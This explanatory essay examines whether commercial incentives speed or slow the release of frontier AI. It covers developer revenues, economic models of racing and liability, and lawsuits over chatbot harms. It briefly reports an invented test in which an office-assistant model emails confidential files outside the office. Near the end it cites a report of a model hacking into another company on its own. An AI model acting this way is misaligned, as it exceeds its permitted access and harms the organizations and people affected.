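# Whether Commercial Incentives Slow or Speed the Deployment of Frontier AI

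## What are the commercial incentives, and what counts as slowing or speeding deployment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models must decide when to deploy each new model, who can use it and under what restrictions. Commercial incentives are the financial reasons that affect those decisions. Some favor waiting, because a harmful product can bring lawsuits, bad press and cancelled contracts. Others favor hurrying, because a company earns nothing from a model until somebody pays to use it, and a rival may deploy one first. Which incentives are stronger affects how far anyone can rely on companies to be careful. It also matters for proposals to nationalize the technology, which would have officials make these decisions instead of company managers.

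### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays for it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform many kinds of task. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and people also use the phrase for the organizations that build it. There are few of them because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

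In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are their main competitors abroad. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to fund them. Their incentives are therefore easier to see, and most of the financial evidence concerns them.

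Frontier AI developers earn money in three main ways. People and small teams pay a subscription for a chat assistant. Software companies pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, based on how much they use. Larger organizations sign contracts that cover their staff or their own products. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*, OpenAI has all three sources of revenue and also shows advertisements to users of its free version.

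Businesses now supply most of the revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the share from business customers who pay by use at roughly 80%. (An S-1 is the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 11,900 businesses each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but business revenue has since overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

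### What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. It follows development, in which a developer collects data, trains the model on it, refines the result and builds it into a product with a user interface and filters.

Deployment takes three forms. In a public release, anyone can sign up to use the model or, in the most open version, download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In a limited release, the developer gives access only to selected customers. In an internal deployment, the developer provides the model to its own staff, or a government provides it to its own agencies. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. A model can therefore be in use for months before outsiders hear of it.

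Anthropic's spending illustrates the difference between development and deployment. According to Kahn, in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and only $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. The research spending goes toward models that might earn money later, while the spending on running models rises and falls with sales. An incentive can affect development without affecting deployment, or the reverse, so a company may train its next model at full speed and still hold back the one it has just finished. The two overlap mainly inside the developer. Once staff use a new model to write code and run experiments, they have deployed it and are also using it to develop its successor.

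### Three things an incentive can change

An invented case illustrates what a company decides. In March, a developer finishes a model that works as an office assistant, reading documents, writing emails and operating software. In 4 of 500 simulated tasks, it emailed a confidential file to an address outside the office. The testers need six weeks to find out whether the model has a fault or their instructions were ambiguous.

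The company can change the date, by waiting for the testers and releasing the model in late April or May. It can change who gets access, by offering the model in March to 40 business customers who agree to keep logs and report anything odd. Or it can change the safeguards, by releasing the model to everyone in March but switching off email to outside addresses and running a second program that scans for confidential files. Waiting costs the company six weeks of sales, a small trial brings in less than a full launch, and an office assistant that cannot email outside addresses is worth less to buyers.

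A brake is an incentive that makes a developer release later, to fewer users, or with more safeguards than it otherwise would. An accelerator makes a developer release sooner, to more users, or with fewer safeguards. Release dates alone are a poor measure of caution because they don't show changes in access or safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them anyway with additional safeguards.

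The three can also move in different directions. If a good filter lets the company launch in March instead of May, the model comes out sooner and with more protection. That deployment isn't simply "faster" or "slower", so anyone describing an incentive's effect has to specify which of the three it changed.

### Four proposed brakes and three proposed accelerators

Four commercial incentives might work as brakes:

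- Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives a developer a reason to fix a dangerous fault before a victim can sue over it.
- Reputation matters because a public failure can drive away users and staff and turn politicians against the company.
- Business customers who build a model into their own work need it to behave predictably, and may refuse one that does not.
- Cautious investors may hold back money, or sell their shares, if they expect a scandal or a costly accident.

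Three might work as accelerators:

- Revenue starts only when customers can use the model, and it pays for the next one; OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, in *a business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that "Revenue funds the next leap."
- Computing commitments are contracts for processing power that developers sign years ahead, and Tully counts $630 billion of them at Anthropic, about 70% of which the company cannot cancel even if it leaves the capacity idle.
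- The race for market share gives each developer a reason to release before its rivals do, since customers who settle on one company's model may stay with it.

Any of these incentives could be too weak to move a launch by even a day, so it takes evidence to show whether each one changes real decisions, and by how much.

### Harm that falls on someone else

A company's financial incentives include only the costs and gains that reach the company. They leave out externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside the decision. Suppose the file that the office assistant leaks is a hospital's patient list. The hospital may cancel its contract and sue, so the developer has a financial reason to worry about the leak. Criminals may also use the list to defraud the patients, who never bought anything from the developer. Most of them will never learn where the leak began. Unless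 a court makes the developer pay for the patients' losses, the developer has no financial reason to count them.

Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, meaning that companies don't pay for all the harm their products do to society. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as many harms from AI are. In one of their examples, people use a system to make sexual images of someone without consent, and the victim bears the psychological and social harm. They say competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Liability could make companies pay for some of these harms, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law does this well for AI, where a harm may involve the developer, the company that built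 the application, the business that deployed it and the user.

The paper describes a mechanism by which companies "may" lack sufficient incentive, but does not estimate how many releases came too early. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The experts held AI developers and governance bodies, such as regulators, most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned. The experts also placed competitive dynamics, the pressure to develop and release quickly to beat rivals, among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic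 harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are.

As the study stresses, the percentage summarizes beliefs and is not a measured frequency. The mismatch between who is responsible and who is exposed is also weaker evidence than it seems. Engineers are responsible for bridges and airliners while the public bears the risk, yet people cross bridges without much worry. A company's incentives depend on how much of the harm comes back to it as a cost.

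Externalities can also make a company release a model too slowly. If a new model would help doctors treat patients better, or help programmers fix security holes in widely used software, many of the people who benefit will never pay the developer. A company that considers only its own profits will ignore those benefits when deciding whether to delay. Whether a profit-seeking company releases too early therefore depends on the size of the harms and benefits it ignores and on what its rivals do.

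### Does the market punish unsafe products or reward speed?

Some people think commercial incentives discourage careless releases, partly because customers can easily leave. According to Kahn, much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or quit with limited or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A leak that frightened two or three of them would hurt the company within weeks. Anthropic also warned investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. Its stock began trading on November 19, 2026, after a share sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so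 bad news can now affect its share price the same day.

People who think the market rewards speed point to the same contracts, which let customers leave an outdated model as quickly as an unsafe one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to models that users disliked, problems over data retention and an impressive new model from OpenAI, none of which was an accident or a safety scandal. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the same quarter, to $10 billion, as demand grew for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as an admission that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

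The sales figures only partly support this second view. Falling behind slowed Anthropic's growth, but its revenue still rose 45% in its "slow" quarter, close to OpenAI's rate.

Both camps agree that customers switch providers, but they disagree about why. The type of harm probably matters a good deal here. A buyer notices within days that a rival's model writes better code, but a safety fault may take months to appear, or may hurt somebody who is not a customer. The first view is therefore most plausible for harms to the buyer, such as a leaked file or a botched invoice, and least plausible for harms to strangers.

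### What would have happened otherwise

The best way to test an incentive's effect is to ask what the company would have done without it. Suppose the developer of the office assistant waits the six weeks. Its lawyers may have feared a lawsuit, its largest customer may have asked for the retest, it may have been short of chips, or its managers may simply have thought that waiting was right. An outsider would see the same delay in each case. The last explanation is possible because not every motive in these companies is financial. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

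Researchers can rarely observe when a model would have been released under different incentives. Developers also keep private much of what they know about safety problems and internal test results, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Company statements are of limited help. Anthropic's S-1 gives about 94 pages to risk factors, but a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every danger it can think of, so listing a risk does not show that it ever delayed a model. It is more useful to study cases where one incentive changes while the rest stay the same, such as a new liability law in one state, or where two developers have similar models but different customers. Internal documents from the time of a decision are also better evidence than later explanations, because the people who wrote them did not yet know how the release would turn out.

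## When would a profit-seeking company release a risky model too early, and when too late?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when a company that cared only about profit would release an AI system. It starts with one company and then adds a rival, which separates the mistakes caused by externalities from those caused by competition. A company without a rival releases too early if it ignores a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, and too late if it ignores a larger share of the benefit. Adding a rival can make the company release earlier or later.

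### One company without rivals

The company has finished a product that it could sell in each of two periods. With probability λ, the product is unsafe. A safe product earns the company 1 in each period it is on sale, and customers gain C beyond what they pay. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as the company releases it. The disaster does D of total harm to society, of which the company must pay L. The company then withdraws the product, and no further harm follows. All amounts are multiples of one period's profit from a safe product, so L = 4 means that a disaster costs the company four periods' profit.

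The company can release the product in the first period or spend that period testing it. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches an unsafe product with probability β. If the test finds nothing, the company can release the product in the second period. The second period counts δ times as much as the first, and δ can exceed 1 if, for example, the market will be larger by then.

An immediate release has an expected profit of

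(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

because a safe product sells in both periods and an unsafe one costs L once. Testing first has an expected profit of

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

because the company gives up the first period's sales but pays for a disaster only if the test misses the fault. Subtracting one from the other shows that immediate release is more profitable when

λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L)

This rule holds if the test is good enough, meaning β > δ/(1 + δ). With a worse test, waiting is never worth the lost sales, so the company releases the product at once if it expects a profit and otherwise drops it.

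Suppose the two periods count equally (δ = 1), the test catches 80% of unsafe products (β = 0.8), and L = 4. The company releases at once if the risk is below about 24%, tests first if it is between 24% and 56%, and never releases if it is above 56%.

The same formula gives society's best timing if we replace the company's profit with the whole benefit, 1 + C, and its liability with the whole harm, D. If C = 4 and D = 40, immediate release is best for society only up to a risk of about 13.5%. A product with a 20% risk is above that limit, but the company expects 0.80 from releasing it at once and 0.64 from testing it first, so it releases at once. Society would gain 2.4 from the tested release but nothing from the immediate one, whose expected harm cancels out its expected benefit.

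### How much should the company pay?

The company's timing matches society's only if

L = D / (1 + C)

To close the gap, the company has to pay the same share of the harm as it collects of the benefit. In the example it collects one-fifth of the benefit (1 out of 5), so it should pay one-fifth of the harm, which is 8. Setting L = 8 lowers the company's limit for immediate release from 24% to 13.5%.

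Making the company pay for all the harm (L = 40) would make it too slow. It would release at once only up to a risk of 3% and would drop the product altogether above 11%, even though society does better with immediate release up to 13.5%. A company can also be too slow under modest liability if the possible harm is small. If D were 12 instead of 40, society would do best with immediate release up to a risk of 34%, but a company facing L = 4 would start holding products back at 24%.

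Whether a company releases a risky model too early or too late therefore depends on two shares that nobody has measured well for frontier AI. Real liability probably falls well short of the ideal for the largest harms, because a company could not afford to pay for them.

### Adding a rival

Choi and colleagues then suppose that two identical companies have similar products ready. If both products are on sale, the companies split the market equally, unless one released in the first period and the other in the second. In that case, the early company keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. This is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from releasing before a rival. Choi and colleagues offer several reasons to expect one in AI. Early users provide data that improves the product, a company with a better model can use it to build the next one, and customers who have fitted an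 AI system into their work find it hard to switch.

The two companies' risks may also be correlated, because AI developers use similar methods. If the risks are fully correlated, either both products are safe or neither is.

Take fully correlated risks, a perfect test, λ = 0.3, L = 4, δ = 2 and k = 0.9. The profit formulas give each company four possible results:

- If both wait, their tests reveal the truth. There is a 70% chance that they split a second-period market worth 2, so each expects 0.70.
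- A company that enters alone has a 70% chance of earning 1 in the first period and 1.8 in the second, which is worth 1.96. Its expected liability is 1.20, leaving 0.76.
- A company that waits while its rival enters has a 70% chance of getting one-tenth of the second-period market, worth 0.14.
- If both enter, they split three periods' worth of profit and one liability bill, and each expects 0.45.

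(The second period counts double here, which is why the two periods are worth three.)

If its rival waits, a company earns 0.76 by entering and 0.70 by waiting. If its rival enters, it earns 0.45 by entering and 0.14 by waiting. Entering is better in both cases, so both companies release in the first period and earn 0.45 each, even though their combined profit would be highest if both waited and earned 0.70 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

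Competition alone causes the early release in this example. A company with the same product and no competitors would expect a payoff of 1.4 from testing first and 0.9 from releasing immediately, so it would wait.

Setting liability at its ideal level does not stop the race either. If C = 4 and D = 20, the ideal liability is 4, which these companies already face. Society would gain 7 if both waited, but both enter and it gains 4.5. Liability makes a company count the harm to victims, but it doesn't remove the other reason to hurry, which is that entering early takes customers from a rival. L would have to exceed about 6.1, roughly 50% above the ideal, for waiting to be the better choice regardless of what the rival did.

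The outcome depends heavily on the size of the first-mover advantage. With the other numbers unchanged, both companies are certain to enter only if an early company keeps more than about 86% of the market, and both wait if it keeps less than about 68%. The example's 90% is therefore a strong assumption, especially since many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice.

The correlation between the two risks also matters. If they were independent, there would be a fair chance that the rival's product proved unsafe and left the market anyway, so a company would gain less by winning customers early. In the example, that makes the race avoidable. Choi and colleagues conclude that a race becomes more likely as AI developers' products grow more alike.

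### Fear of missing out, and waiting for someone else to go first

Small changes to the numbers produce two quite different situations. The table gives each company's expected profit, with L = 4 and fully correlated risks throughout.

| Situation | Both wait | Enter alone | Left behind | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain race (λ = 0.3, β = 1, δ = 2, k = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
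| Fear of missing out (same, but δ = 1) | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Waiting for the rival (λ = 0.28, β = 0.75, δ = 1, k = 0.6) | 0.115 | 0.032 | 0.288 | 0.16 |

In the fear-of-missing-out case, the later market is half as valuable. A company does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait (a payoff of 0.35 against 0.13), and by entering if it expects its rival to enter (0.10 against 0.07). Both waiting and both entering are stable outcomes, and the companies may end up both entering, which is worse for them, merely because each expects the other to enter.

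In this case, a believable promise to wait could be enough to prevent a race, because neither company would gain by breaking it. In the certain race, the companies would also need a way to enforce the promise, since each would gain by breaking it. Choi and colleagues find that including fear of missing out greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race can happen.

The bottom row shows the opposite failure, releasing too late. The test is imperfect, and a company loses little by being late because the early one keeps only 60% of the market. If a rival releases first, everyone learns whether the product is safe, including the company that waited. Being left behind is therefore the most profitable position here, so both companies hold back. Together they earn 0.23, but they would have earned 0.32 by entering. If liability is at its ideal level, society also loses from this delay.

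Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In the version they study most closely, companies tend to release too early when the risk is lower and too late when it is higher. At the highest risks, competition makes no difference because no company would release early anyway.

### When companies also choose how much to spend on safety

In these calculations, the product's risk is fixed. Real developers can lower it by spending more on safety, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves this out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include that choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the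 chance of a catastrophe.

When a fixed amount of resources is spread over more companies, each puts a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the company more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

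*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument, mainly about countries. If a disaster would strike everyone, each racer faces it whether it enters the race or stays out, so only the prize affects its decision. This reasoning depends on the racer believing that its own entry adds little to the danger, which a company with only one or two serious rivals would find hard to believe.

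The Chicago result also implies that giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend part of the extra money on safety. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. In a market with few developers, a tax or a limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk of one.

All of this assumes that safety and speed compete for the same money, which isn't true for many ordinary faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident. An AI office assistant that emails confidential files to strangers is a bad product, and its developer has to fix it to compete. The paper also argues that AI companies neglect research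 on rare catastrophes, and the Chicago result is most convincing for those risks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a related race, in how fast companies do research rather than when they release. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. Gan assumed the 18 months, based on a forecasting group's scenario, so only the comparison between the two times is a result.

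Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve by slowing down. They find that if a company can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's calculation, the rivals only partly follow, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

### An experiment with real players

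In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to play an AI race in pairs, with each player acting as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more within the round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

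Only winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and could each expect only 5 units of the prize, while two who always chose Safe would get 50 each.

The analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 choices, from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted it would. Their prediction that a player's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe also failed.

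The 10% group was added later, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap between 64% and 56% may partly reflect differences between the players.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. That looks like the fear-of-missing-out case, where the best choice depends on what the other company does. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some situations, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

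The experiment showed that people in a competition tended to match each other. It can't show that competition made them less careful, because no group played without a rival. Players risking a £2 prize may also behave differently from managers who have lawyers, a board and months to decide.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on AI language models playing similar races. The models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind, and the paper describes its findings as exploratory.

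### What if the harm is permanent, the companies differ or nobody knows the risk?

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That is reasonable for a chat assistant that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take those back. If the harm continued through the second period, the single company in the first example would release immediately only up to a risk of about 12%, instead of 24%. Society's limit would also halve, to about 6.5%, so the company would still tolerate nearly twice the risk it should.

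Companies' incentives change more when a disaster would ruin all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. In this model, greater danger makes it easier for them to hold back together. So does greater patience, because a patient company cares more about the future profits it could lose. In the two-company example above, giving more weight to the future instead turned an avoidable race into a certain one, because the companies were competing for a larger share of a later market that would exist whatever happened.

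Even so, shared danger does not guarantee that companies will hold back. When the danger is moderate, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop only if their rivals stop, so a company that can't see whether its rivals have stopped may carry on.

Two companies can also both release early because one of them has less to lose from a disaster. Suppose that one company in the fear-of-missing-out case would pay only 2 for a disaster, perhaps because it operates where lawsuits are rare. It expects 0.73 from entering alone and 0.35 from waiting, so it enters. The other company then expects 0.10 from entering and 0.07 from waiting, so it enters too. If both companies had faced the original, higher cost of a disaster, they could both have waited.

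The calculations also cover only all-or-nothing releases. A developer can instead offer a product to 40 customers and learn much of what a full launch would reveal, while exposing fewer people to harm. This option should reduce the problems of releasing too early and too late, since it costs less than a full launch and still brings in some early customers.

The assumption that everyone knows the risk is probably the least realistic. Ideal liability works only if the company's own estimate is right. With the ideal L = 8 from the first example, a company that believes the risk is 10% releases at once, but if the true risk is 30%, it should have tested first. When several companies have similar products, the one with the lowest estimate tends to release first, and its estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose work Choi and colleagues discuss, find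 that taxing a developer for the harm it may cause does not produce the best timing when regulators can't observe what the developer believes. They propose separate rules for early experiments and for public release.

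## Does the threat of lawsuits slow releases?

Choi and colleagues model a company's liability as a known sum, but in practice it depends on whether victims sue, what courts decide and how much the company can pay. Lawsuits have already pushed companies to restrict consumer chatbots, especially for children, but there is no clear public case of a lawsuit delaying a frontier model. The threat also weakens as the possible harm grows, so lawyers and economists have proposed stricter rules and compulsory insurance.

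### How expecting to pay changes a decision

Suppose a release could do $100 million of harm to other people, and the developer can buy safety reviews for $1 million each. Without a review, the chance of harm is 10%. One review cuts it to 5%, a second to 3% and a third to 2.5%. The first review prevents $5 million of expected harm, the second $2 million and the third $0.5 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will buy two reviews, because the third costs more than it saves. If each review takes three weeks, the two reviews delay the release by six weeks.

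Economists call this the efficient level of care, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* defines as the point where the cost of a little more precaution equals its benefit to society. The example leaves out customers' gains from the model, which lower the ideal payment in Choi and colleagues' calculations. The developer will take this much care only if it expects to pay for the harm. If victims would recover only a quarter of their losses, it would pay at most $25 million and would buy one review.

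### Negligence and product liability

Under negligence law, a company is liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Following industry practice isn't a complete defense. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for skipping a cheap test that all its rivals skip too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

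Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries that a defective product causes. In its strict form, the victim must prove the defect and the injury but not that the seller was careless. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product in this sense or closer to a service or speech.

An early test was Megan Garcia's October 2024 suit in Florida against Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Garcia alleged that one of the characters had encouraged her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to take his own life. She argued for strict liability on the ground that the harm came from a foreseeable use of the product, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.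 She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

Plaintiffs have a harder case when a user deliberately hurts someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts broadly accept that argument, developers will have little to fear from lawsuits over crimes that users commit with their models, including attacks with biological weapons.

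### What companies changed after people sued

In December 2024, about seven weeks after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18, along with parental controls. Fortune (2026) reports that in October 2025 the company said it would ban minors from open-ended chats. The service had opened to the public in 2022, so by then children had been using it for about three years.

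OpenAI reacted faster. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. Fortune reports that the company denies its product was responsible for his death.

Both companies added safeguards long before any verdict, and Character.AI also gave up users by banning teens from talking to its chatbots. It is harder to say how much of this the lawsuits caused, because pressure from regulators arrived at the same time. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) links the ban to both. The timing is also evidence against deterrence in the strict sense, in which a company takes care before anyone gets hurt. Jain, a critic interviewed in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*,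 said that age limits should have been part of the original release and that the ban left the incentives behind the product's design unchanged.

More suits have followed, over a wider range of harms. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a fourth case, parents blame ChatGPT for the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her epilepsy medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot helped a woman plan to kill her husband. If plaintiffs win cases like these, developers will have a financial reason to restrict medical advice and to protect people who never used the product.

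### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

Character.ai would have been in financial trouble even if no one had sued it. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court documents that Koebler (2026) obtained for *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent an average of about $7 million a month on computing and another $2.5 million on staff. Legal costs made this worse, but it would have needed new investors or a buyer without them.

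Character.AI kept its service running in bankruptcy too, while it looked for a buyer. Dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their notice gave a figure of more than 20 million monthly users.

The case is also weak evidence about frontier AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, to save money, Character.AI had stopped building its own large models and was adapting models published by other developers. Google, which settled alongside Character.AI, has far more money to pay claims and does not face a comparable risk of failing because of them.

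### Why the threat weakens as the harm grows

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell set out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $30 million treats a $100 million accident as a $30 million accident, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it wouldn't have paid without insurance.

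If the developer from the first example can pay at most $30 million, its expected total cost, including any reviews, is $3 million with no review, $2.5 million with one, and $2.9 million with two. It therefore buys one review. If it can pay at most $15 million, it buys none.

| Most the developer can pay | Reviews if it pays for any harm | Reviews if it pays only when negligent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 | 2 |
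| $30 million | 1 | 2 |
| $15 million | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that courts regard two reviews as reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the cheapest option for a developer with $30 million is then to spend $2 million on two reviews, because it will owe nothing if an accident happens anyway. Shavell found that, in general, being unable to pay weakens negligence rules less than strict liability.

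The largest developers can pay for a great deal of harm, so this problem arises mostly with catastrophes. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is nearly 200 times the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its record share sale. If a model helped someone start a pandemic of that size, its developer could pay for only a small fraction of the harm.

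Victims may also be unable to show which model was involved. Courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If an attacker used one of four similar chatbots and nobody can tell which, each has a 25% chance of being responsible, so all four developers could escape paying. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980 by letting women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug collect from its manufacturers according to their market shares. It is unclear whether courts would do the same for AI. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can search its logs, but nobody has complete logs for a model that people download and run themselves.

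Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge did not decide until September that the case belonged in state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). A company may release several models before it learns whether the first was defective. Damages due years later also matter less to managers who need revenue now.

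Some disasters would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, or no working court to hear it. The law can compensate people only after a harm, so a developer can expect to pay nothing for causing human extinction, however reckless it was. Companies may also expect the government to cover part of their losses after a smaller disaster.

### Punitive damages, strict liability and a draft law

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They would do this by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe. Suppose a fault gives each release a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the fault. The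 expected catastrophic harm is $10 million per release. Since only one release in a thousand leads to the minor accident, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages each time to collect an average of $10 million per release.

That calculation also shows the main difficulties. A plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million, because at one in a billion the extra damages would fall to $10 million. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual damages will seldom be constitutional. If the minor accident did $5 million of damage, a ninefold award would add only $45 million. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses. Even so, suitable cases may already exist. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*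 (Swenson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. The direct losses from such an incident could be small compared with the danger it revealed.

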